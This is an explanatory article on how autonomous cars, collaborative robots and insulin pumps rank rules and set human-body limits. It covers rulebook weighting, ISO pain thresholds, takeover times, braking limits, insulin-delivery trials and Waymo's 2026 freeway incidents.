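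Unequal weights avoid this. With weights of 100 for clearance, 10 for the line and 1 for progress, the original options total 30, 6.1 and 1, so the car waits, as it does under strict priority. In the wider lane, squeezing past totals only 0.1, so the car goes ahead. But the result now depends on the units. If someone measures clearance in centimetres and keeps the same weights, the same millimetre adds 10 to the total and the car waits again. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary from one situation to another and are easy to misinterpret.

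They keep the strict order but group violations into intervals. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as a worse one. In their main example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
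|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. These multipliers are also weights, but they follow from the number of intervals. The lane level never exceeds 3, so it cannot outweigh one step of progress, and the two lower rules together cannot outweigh a collision. The planner can then minimise a single number while keeping the strict order of the rules.

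The third trajectory gets further than the second, so it would rank higher under a strict order without intervals. With intervals, the two count as equal on progress, and their ranking depends on the lane rule. The lane score also has to reflect how long a violation lasts. The first two trajectories stray equally far from the lane, so a score based only on the greatest distance would be the same for both.

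Intervals do not remove the problem completely, because two trajectories that differ by only a millimetre can still fall on either side of a boundary. Narrower intervals make each jump smaller but bring back the original sensitivity. In 10,000 randomly generated test problems, Halder and colleagues found that results came closer to the strict order as the number of intervals grew. This is reassuring for a designer who wants the strict order, but one who finds it too sensitive has to use judgement about driving, rather than optimisation, to decide which differences matter.

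Intervals also don't help with an endless wait, because progress ranks below the rule against crossing the line however long the delay. The progress rule could be split in two, much as Censi and colleagues split collisions by fault. Avoiding short delays could stay at the bottom, while a rule against blocking the road for more than two minutes could rank above the rule against crossing the line. The car would then wait behind the cyclist for two minutes and cross the line once the road was clear.

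Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve any deliberate violation. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the approver is a person, a fleet could face the same kind of queue as in the San Francisco blackout.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The scores described so far require that the car can predict what will happen. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. The risk measure turns the range of possible scores into one number, such as the average or the worst case. The rule's new score is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. Once the risk for a high-ranking rule is within its threshold, the car stops trying to reduce it, and lower-ranked rules can influence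 the choice.

The paper's example has a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Action | Chance of a collision | Square of collision speed | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Slight delay |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | Delay and discomfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | 0 | 1 metre out of lane |

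Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both and are not ranked against each other. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is giving way.

- If a collision risk of 0.1% is acceptable, the car should keep going, since that breaks no other rule.
- If it is not, the car should brake hard, or move sideways if leaving the lane by a metre is acceptable.
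- If the car considers only the worst case and tolerates a squared collision speed of, say, 200, it should slow gently, the action most likely to end in a collision.

Even though the order of the rules never changes, each action is best under some setting. A regulator who fixed only the order would therefore leave much of the car's behaviour undetermined. The threshold can also recreate the problem of tiny gains, because a risk just above it still outweighs any loss on a lower rule.

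### Priorities in real time

A planner that solves a separate problem for each priority level may be too slow for driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) instead solves one problem that penalises violations of higher-priority rules far more heavily. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and multiplies the square of each violation by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

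They describe this as a bias towards the higher tiers, not a guarantee. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a breach of a traffic rule. Squaring also makes the penalty for small breaches very low. A violation of 0.01 in the regulation tier adds a penalty of 10, the same as a violation of about 0.32 in the comfort tier. This makes the planner somewhat more proportionate than strict priority would, but even the collision rule is soft, and the planner relaxed that constraint on 2.5% of steps.

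The team tested the planner in a simulator on 150 recorded traffic scenes, chosen mainly for their complexity. The planner made a new plan ten times a second. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, and a time limit reduced the longest from 5.74 seconds to 104 milliseconds.

| Driver | Compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules |
|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human | 93.7% |
| Planner with four tiers | 93.6% |
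| Simple reactive planner | 91.8% |
| Planner that picks the best of 15 proposals | 91.5% |

These percentages are useful for comparing drivers but are not safety rates, because moments when a rule does not apply count as compliance. The planner also did worse than the human on some rules, which the average does not show. It complied 2.9 percentage points less often with the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points less often with the speed limit, mainly in the hardest scenes.

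To check whether the tiers mattered, the researchers gave all four the same weight. The gap between the planner and the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising every weight to the highest value widened it to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from ranking the tiers and not just from heavier penalties. The effect is modest, and the simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings.

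### Should priorities come from law, surveys or driving data?

With 19 rules, there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, makes the choice manageable by ranking groups of rules. By default, safety-critical rules come first, followed by compliance with road structure, such as staying on the correct side. A user can change the order for a particular context, for instance by ranking progress above compliance with road structure for an ambulance on duty.

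They compared this default order with human judgements from an earlier dataset, in which people chose one trajectory from each pair across 92 scenes. The order agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgements, reached 82.3%. The room for improvement may be small, because the typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

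Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate order to each scene by swapping groups whenever this improved agreement, which rose to about 86%. This figure seems to measure how well the orders fit judgements already collected, so agreement could be lower in new scenes. The changes still show where people disagreed with the default order. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

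Such surveys can show that the right order depends on context, but their results also depend on how the rules are written. When the researchers used the car's centre instead of its whole body to judge whether it was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two points. The comparison also left out progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset, so it cannot show whether people would want a car to cross the line to pass a cyclist.

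Driving data are more plentiful and reflect local custom, but they also include bad habits. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 miles an hour where most people drive at 80. A system that learned its priorities from those drivers might well rank the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

Using human driving as the standard also rewards imitation. Two of the 25 rules in the test by Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how closely the car followed the recorded human, so the human scored 100% on them by definition and the planner scored 10.1 points lower. On all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. But on the safety and regulatory rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

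Law is the most predictable source of priorities and the easiest to challenge in public, but traffic codes seldom rank their rules. The UK Highway Code's distinction between "must" and "should" is one of the few clues, and it doesn't resolve a conflict between two "must" rules. Censi and colleagues want regulators to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and would leave most of the rest to manufacturers. Details such as how much room to leave beside a parked car could then be learned from data. As long as the safety rules stay at the top, a car that learns from bad drivers can become less considerate without learning to trade safety for speed.

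## How are the limits of the human body built into defaults?

Software needs specific numbers for human limits, such as how much force a hand can take or how long a driver needs to look up from a book, because a rulebook can rank harm to people above everything else without specifying them. Engineers usually get such a number by measuring a group of people, picking a point in the results and applying it to whoever is present. The same number can then be too lax for one person and needlessly strict for another.

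### Keeping a robot arm at a distance

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out how they could share a space with people. The international standards body ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, the main standard for installing industrial robots. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new text because the safety of a robot arm depends on the job it does. For example, an arm carrying a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous than one carrying a large box of paper tissues.

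One of the two main methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), factories typically divide the floor into three zones instead of measuring how fast people move. The robot runs at full speed when the person is far away, slows down when they come closer and stops when they enter the innermost zone.

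The size of the innermost zone comes from the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives as a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
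- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a shorter version, which assumes steady braking and puts all the sensing errors into C:

S_p = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the robot's reaction time and a is its deceleration.

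Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s². Let C be 0.1 metres.

- The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half-second the person walks 0.8 metres.
- The arm travels 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking.
- With the 0.1 metres for sensing errors, the total is 1.2 metres.

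| Assumption changed | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.68 |
| Person is known to be standing still | 0.4 |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.9 |

Two-thirds of the distance in the first row comes from the person's walking speed. The figure used, 1.6 m/s, is a convention from another standard, ISO 13855, and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that it applies when nobody monitors the person's actual speed. This assumed speed has a large effect even on small machines. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a light arm moving at 0.5 m/s needed about 0.8 metres of separation.

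A person running at 3 m/s would reach the arm in the example before it stopped. The robot also has to slow down for someone who stands at a bench a metre away all day, even though that person isn't walking towards it.

Measuring the person removes much of this error. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that track a person's pose continuously and work out everywhere the person could reach, much as Pek and Althoff do for traffic. The robot can then keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, as long as the tracking is not interrupted.

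A factory can also fit the zones to the workplace instead of the individual. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a camera records where people stand over time, and software turns the positions into heat maps. The software then proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. This can reveal a zone that is badly placed for the work. But the heat maps show where people usually stand, and a visitor who walks in from an unusual side still needs the full separation distance.

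### Letting a robot touch a person

The second method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it gentle. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a body part that cannot get away (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). Standing still is a poor fallback for a robot that has clamped someone's hand, because the hand stays trapped until the arm moves.

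To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the principle, which is that the kinetic energy transferred in the collision must stay below what the spring can absorb at the maximum permitted force. This gives

v_max = F × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h)/k)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

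With illustrative values of 100 newtons for the force limit, 25,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, and masses of 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the body part, the robot may move at about 0.22 m/s, which is very slow for a factory. The speed limit is proportional to the force limit, so halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that faster applications will often do better with separation monitoring or ordinary fencing.

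### Whose pain set the limits?

Many of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on one set of experiments at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by the German accident insurers that funded the work, reports on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. The researchers tested 29 places on each volunteer's body in three rounds.

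DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) measured pain thresholds by holding a volunteer's body part still and pressing a small square plunger with rounded edges against it. The force rose almost linearly until the volunteer pressed a button to signal pain.

| Place tested | 10th percentile (N) | Median (N) | 90th percentile (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 | 15 | 26 |
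| Pad of the index finger | 35 | 58 | 102 |

At both places, the less sensitive volunteers tolerated nearly three times as much force as the more sensitive ones. If everything else in the speed formula stayed the same, a robot could move nearly three times as fast beside the less sensitive volunteers. DGUV attributes most of the variation to differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age mattered little within the range tested.

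The committee that wrote the specification set the pain limit at the third quartile of this distribution, the value below which three-quarters of the measurements fall. About three-quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain by the time the pressure got that high, so the limit does not protect three-quarters of people from pain.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found the same pattern in a separate experiment. Volunteers began to feel pain below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Only a few of those who reached that maximum had minor bruises.

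The limits are therefore more cautious about injury than about pain. The Mainz team counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV regards the thresholds as a safe limit for clamping and pressing at the tested places on healthy people, but adds that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". The sample also included no children and nobody over 66. A person with nerve damage might feel no pain and so lack the warning that makes others pull away.

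The plunger pressed slowly, so the experiments do not cover impacts. Han, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* that the specification took its impact limits from published literature. They swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 volunteers, starting at 0.8 m/s and raising the speed in steps until it hurt. The sharper of two contact surfaces typically caused pain at a lower force, so a single force limit for each body part seems doubtful.

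The sample was even narrower than the one in Mainz. Too few women applied, so all 37 participants were men aged 19 to 32. Han and colleagues also excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and many other long-term conditions. Such exclusions protect volunteers, but they leave researchers with the least information about the people most likely to be hurt.

The omissions partly match the scope of the factory standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers workplaces where the people present are working adults and excludes healthcare and places open to the public. But many working adults have diabetes or high blood pressure. A designer who uses the same numbers for care robots applies them to patients whom both the experiments and the standard left out.

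Better data have been slow to change the limits. According to DGUV (2019), the research institute Fraunhofer IFF worked on refined limits intended to inform a revision of ISO/TS 15066. Yet Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 standard kept the old values for all 29 places on the body. The annex containing them is still only informative, whereas the method for calculating separation distance has become binding. But installers must now measure the forces and pressures of a contact, so the old values matter more in practice than before.

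### How long does a driver need?

A Level 3 car depends on another human limit, the time a person takes to resume driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) was the first international regulation for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without commands from the driver.

When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down in its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe fault, in which case it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

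Ten seconds is generous for an average driver. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But when Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over without urgency in a 2017 simulator study, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so these times are weak evidence about emergencies.

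Takeover time also measures when drivers act, which may be well before they drive properly. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car that allows ten seconds for the handover could give control to someone whose hands are on the wheel but who does not yet understand the traffic.

Waiting longer for the driver is difficult because the car has to keep driving in the meantime. Later amendments allow automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². It can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit on its map but often not for debris in the road, so it must be able to deal with such hazards itself, whatever the driver does.

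### Braking without hurting the passengers

Regulation No. 157 also limits how hard the car brakes when nobody takes over. The car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², although it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver or after a severe failure.

The same figure appears in the 2026 UN rules for fully automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs records a May 2026 proposal that sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table and ties it to fallback to a mitigated risk condition. The table is in the annex on test scenarios and behavioural competencies, the driving skills a vehicle has to demonstrate. An earlier draft had the number in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. In June, GlobalAutoRegs described the entries as "deceleration limits".

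The figure applies only to how hard a vehicle brakes when it stops as a fallback. Using it as a general cap on braking would be dangerous when a child runs into the road. A car that has lost a sensor but has a clear lane ahead can usually stop gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react.

Passengers are affected by how suddenly braking begins as well as how strong it is. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed (m/s³). Seated people wearing belts tolerate a good deal of braking and jerk. The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, lets a car above 72 km/h brake automatically at an average of up to 3.5 m/s², with jerk of up to 2.5 m/s³.

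Standing passengers need time to shift their weight to avoid falling. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles therefore set stricter limits for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers. Their combined forward and sideways acceleration should stay within 2.4 m/s², and jerk within 5 m/s³. At the maximum permitted jerk, braking takes about half a second to reach the acceleration limit.

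| Braking rate (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 10 m/s, after braking builds up (m) |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 6.3 |

A driverless bus that always braked gently enough for standing passengers would need about 8 metres more to stop than one that used the UN fallback figure. If a pedestrian is 15 metres away, braking gently protects the passengers but puts the pedestrian at greater risk. The bus can avoid much of this conflict by driving more slowly where people may step out. It could also brake harder when every passenger is seated, if its sensors can reliably detect this.

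### When the body is part of the control loop

An insulin pump continuously delivers insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Too little lets glucose rise. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin of their own, so after some hours with too little, their blood can become dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis.

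In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the pump. Three defaults protect the user when ordinary control is not enough.

**Suspension on low glucose.** The insulin pump stops when the glucose reading falls below a threshold, often around 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Like braking a car, stopping the pump takes time to have its full effect, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. Newer systems therefore stop the pump when the software predicts a low, instead of waiting for it.

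An automated insulin pump's software estimates how much of the insulin delivered earlier is still active, meaning it has yet to act, and caps the total. Suppose a person takes 6 units at noon and the software assumes that the effect fades evenly over four hours. At two o'clock, 3 units remain active. With a cap of 5 units, the pump may add no more than 2, however high the glucose reading is. Like a barrier function, the cap allows less additional insulin as the active amount approaches the limit.

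The cap depends on an accurate estimate of how much insulin is still active. If this person's insulin really takes six hours to fade, 4 units are still active at two o'clock. The pump would add 2 units and bring the total to 6, above its cap, and its display would show nothing unusual.

When an automated insulin system stops receiving sensor readings, it can no longer tell whether glucose is rising or falling. Many systems then return to the basal rate, the steady background dose that the user and clinician programmed. After about 20 minutes without readings, Insulet's Omnipod 5 instead delivers the lower of the preset rate and the rate it has learned, because over a short period too much insulin is more dangerous than too little.

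### What the insulin trials found

The early test of automatic suspension was the ASPIRE In-Home trial, which Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2013. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 16 to 70, to use a sensor and pump with or without automatic suspension for three months. All had had low glucose at night during a trial run. With suspension, the pump stopped for up to two hours when the glucose reading reached the threshold, unless the user intervened.

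Lows at night were about 32% less frequent with suspension, and a measure combining their depth and duration fell by about 38%. Four people in the comparison group had a severe low and nobody in the suspension group did, though these numbers are too small to show much on their own. Long-term average glucose changed by about the same amount in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The two-hour pause therefore seems to have prevented lows without a serious increase in high glucose.

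After 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours, the mean reading was about 93 mg/dL, which is a good result. But the standard deviation was 41 mg/dL, so some people were still low and others were well above normal.

More recent trials have tested systems that can raise the insulin dose as well as stop it. In a 2025 trial by Yogish Kudva and colleagues, 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who already used insulin either received an automated system or continued with their usual treatment. After 13 weeks, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with automation, and from 51% to 52% without it. One person in the automated group had a severe episode of low blood glucose.

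Trials of this length often miss rare equipment failures. In 2024, a faulty phone app for a Tandem insulin pump drained pump batteries, and some pumps shut down early. By mid-April, the US Food and Drug Administration had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. The only software default that helps when a pump is losing power is an alarm early enough for the user to switch to injections.

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could read too low for long periods. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. A false low reading can lead people to eat sugar unnecessarily or skip insulin they need. An automated pump that relied on such a sensor would wrongly suspend insulin delivery, and the user would see what looked like a safety feature working correctly.

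### Fixed or personal limits?

A fixed limit is useful because people can test it before anyone is at risk. For example, an installer can measure a robot's contact force and compare it with a published value. The robot does not need to recognise the person in front of it, which matters when a cleaner or a new employee reaches in. The Mainz experiments, which caused few bruises, and the results of ASPIRE both suggest that a single threshold can prevent a good deal of harm.

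Making a fixed limit strict enough for nearly everyone can slow a machine considerably, though. For the finger pad, moving from the median pain threshold to the 10th percentile would cut the permitted force from 58 to 35 newtons and slow the robot by about 40%. One volunteer in ten would still feel pain. Strict limits can also lead people to work around them. DGUV mentions people's impulse to bypass safety guards, and thinks collaborative robots could reduce it because they leave the work area open.

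The best evidence for fitting limits to each person comes from insulin delivery. In a 2022 trial, 219 people with type 1 diabetes used the bionic pancreas, a device that starts from body weight alone and then learns the person's needs, while another 107 continued their usual care. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over several months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low blood sugar was somewhat more frequent with the device (17.7 against 10.8 events per 100 person-years), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the trial compared the device only with usual care, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from learning rather than from automation in general.

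There is no comparable trial for robots that adapt to a worker's pain threshold. Such robots would be awkward to use in a factory because the employer would need to test each worker and store the results, and the robot would have to identify whose hand was in the way. Adapting to position and speed is more promising, since sensors can measure both from moment to moment without medical information.

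Personal limits can fail in a new way, because the machine's information about the person may be wrong. Designers can limit the harm by letting a system adapt only within fixed bounds and by giving it a default for when the information is missing. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s already works like this. A robot that tracks people can use their measured speed, and if it loses track of them, it can go back to assuming that they are walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

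No single figure of that kind would be safe for everyone who uses an insulin pump. A basal rate that keeps a large adult healthy could kill a small child, so even the fallback rate has to be set for each person. It also has to be kept up to date, because a rate programmed in the spring may be too high for someone who has since lost weight and too low for someone with a fever. The pump returns to that rate when it loses its sensor readings, so an outdated setting does the most damage when the software is least able to detect the problem.

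## How can a machine follow social norms that no code states?

When debris lies on a California freeway, the Highway Patrol may run a traffic break. An officer drives ahead of the traffic with lights on, slows down and weaves across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This leaves an empty stretch of road where other people can clear the debris.

The state's driver handbook describes the manoeuvre and tells drivers not to pass the patrol car, but many people meet their first traffic break without having read about it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind on the reasoning that an officer swerving about with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". Drivers make inferences like this all the time, and a driverless car needs some substitute for them.

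### A driverless car at a traffic break

On 6 November 2026, officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco to clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually fell back and waited with the other traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it had also driven briefly onto the shoulder.

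*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* mentions protocols for freeway driving that Waymo developed with the Highway Patrol. But the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about this incident, before or after, so the officers had to improvise with their patrol cars.

A traffic break protects people working on the road ahead only if every vehicle stays behind it. Hogan thinks the Waymo would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but workers who think a road is closed don't watch for cars.

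Planning software can misclassify a traffic break as an ordinary chance to overtake, because there is a slow vehicle in front, a gap beside it and a clear road beyond. There may be no red light, cone or sign to indicate otherwise. The only evidence is the patrol car's odd driving, which is hard to explain except as a message to other drivers.

### Closed lanes and a freeway ban

The traffic break came after months of trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers the events up to June. Rivers and Potter report most of the later events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

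| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, in six events |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
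| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars the cars from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

According to the recall report, the software in the May events failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second fault is a badly ordered rulebook, which can lead a car to drive between the cones even when it detects them correctly.

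The June software gave work zones a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but the report mentions this only for possible work zones. The improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280 if the car didn't classify the debris clearance as a work zone.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, had already criticised the company after the earlier recall for relying on quick fixes that did not hold. The autumn incidents support that criticism. The DMV similarly found in its notice that the earlier restriction and corrective actions had not been enough, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*.

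The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the traffic break, but its spokesperson based the finding on repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five markets where it had offered them, including three outside California. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

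Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and because Waymo had no finished remedy at the end of November, the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns people who direct traffic at intersections. A traffic break may involve no cones and nobody standing at an intersection, so it fits neither description well.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all driving. Traffic breaks and night-time lane closures are a tiny part of that, so a car could handle them badly every time without changing the average much.

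### Obeying a person in the road

The intersection recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

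Temporal logic shows how such a fault can arise. Consider two ways to write the duty to obey a raised hand:

- G(hand visible → stopped) requires the car to stand still whenever it can see the hand.
- G(hand raised → (stopped U released)) requires the car to stand still from the moment the hand goes up until the officer waves it on.

Both formulas give the same result while the officer is in view. If a passing lorry hides the officer, the first formula lets the car go and the second does not. Human drivers follow the second, usually without noticing that they have remembered anything.

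The second formula also has a gap, because the car waits forever if the officer walks away without waving. The car needs a further default, such as asking a remote assistant after half a minute, though a fleet's requests could then pile up as they did during San Francisco's blackout.

Hogan raises other cases. Someone who isn't a police officer may wave the car through a red light, or an officer may send it down a road that leads to a freeway it is not allowed to use. For the first case, a designer could make the car stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but require strong evidence of authority before it passes a red light. Mistakes would then mostly cause delay. However, pranksters could also stop the car whenever they liked. A company might accept that on a quiet street, but a passenger being followed at night would not.

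### Written rules and personal space

Researchers who build robots for corridors and pavements have worked on unwritten norms for longer than most car makers, and they call their aim socially compliant navigation. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work and divides the aim into comfort (keeping a suitable distance), naturalness (moving smoothly) and sociability (following customs such as passing on the right).

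The most direct method is to write the custom into the software. In 2009, Rachel Kirby and colleagues gave a robot's planner a constraint to keep to the right of a hallway. In 2017, Yu Fan Chen and colleagues trained a robot by trial and error, with a reward term that favoured passing on the customary side. Without that term, left and right were equally good, and two machines that chose differently could block each other.

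Personal space usually enters as a cost that falls with distance. Suppose a robot minimises

extra time + w × exp(−d²/0.72)

where d is its distance from a person in metres, time is in seconds and w is the weight on personal space. The robot can pass close to someone, swing wide or wait for the person to leave. The figures are invented.

| Option | Distance (m) | Extra time (s) | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 3 | Total, w = 50 |
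|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Swing wide | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Wait | Far away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot with the lowest weight passes very close, one with the middle weight takes a wider path, and one with the highest weight waits. Setting w therefore means choosing a norm, as does ranking the rules in a rulebook.

Penalties like this work well when the custom is about distance, but they would make matters worse in a traffic break. A car penalised for being near the patrol car could reduce the penalty by moving onto the shoulder, where there is plenty of room. A written rule against passing a weaving patrol car with its lights on would work better, and a programmer could have found that instruction in the handbook. But written rules fail in situations nobody anticipated.

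### Learning from what people do

A robot can also learn customs by watching people. Golchoubian and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair that learned from observations of pedestrians to keep right, though no programmer had stated the rule.

A machine can learn unwritten norms from human behaviour in two main ways. Behavioural cloning trains software to take the action that a person took in a similar situation. It is simple, but small errors can lead the robot into situations that are absent from the data, where its next action is even worse. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective that would make the observed behaviour sensible. If people regularly take an extra second to pass a stranger at 1.2 metres instead of 0.4 metres, the weight w in the example must be above about 1.5. If they don't stand and wait for five seconds, w must be below about 30. The robot can then apply the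 weight in a new corridor.

Larger collections of data have made such methods easier to test. In 2022, Haresh Karnan and colleagues released SCAND, which contains 8.7 hours of recordings of people steering robots politely through public spaces over about 25 miles. Amir Hossain Raj and colleagues later used it to compare planners. An ordinary geometric planner, which treats people as obstacles, matched the human demonstrations in a large share of situations. A hybrid that used the geometric planner by default and switched to a learned one when needed performed best. This suggests that a robot can often move politely just by navigating competently, and that learning matters most in the remaining cases.

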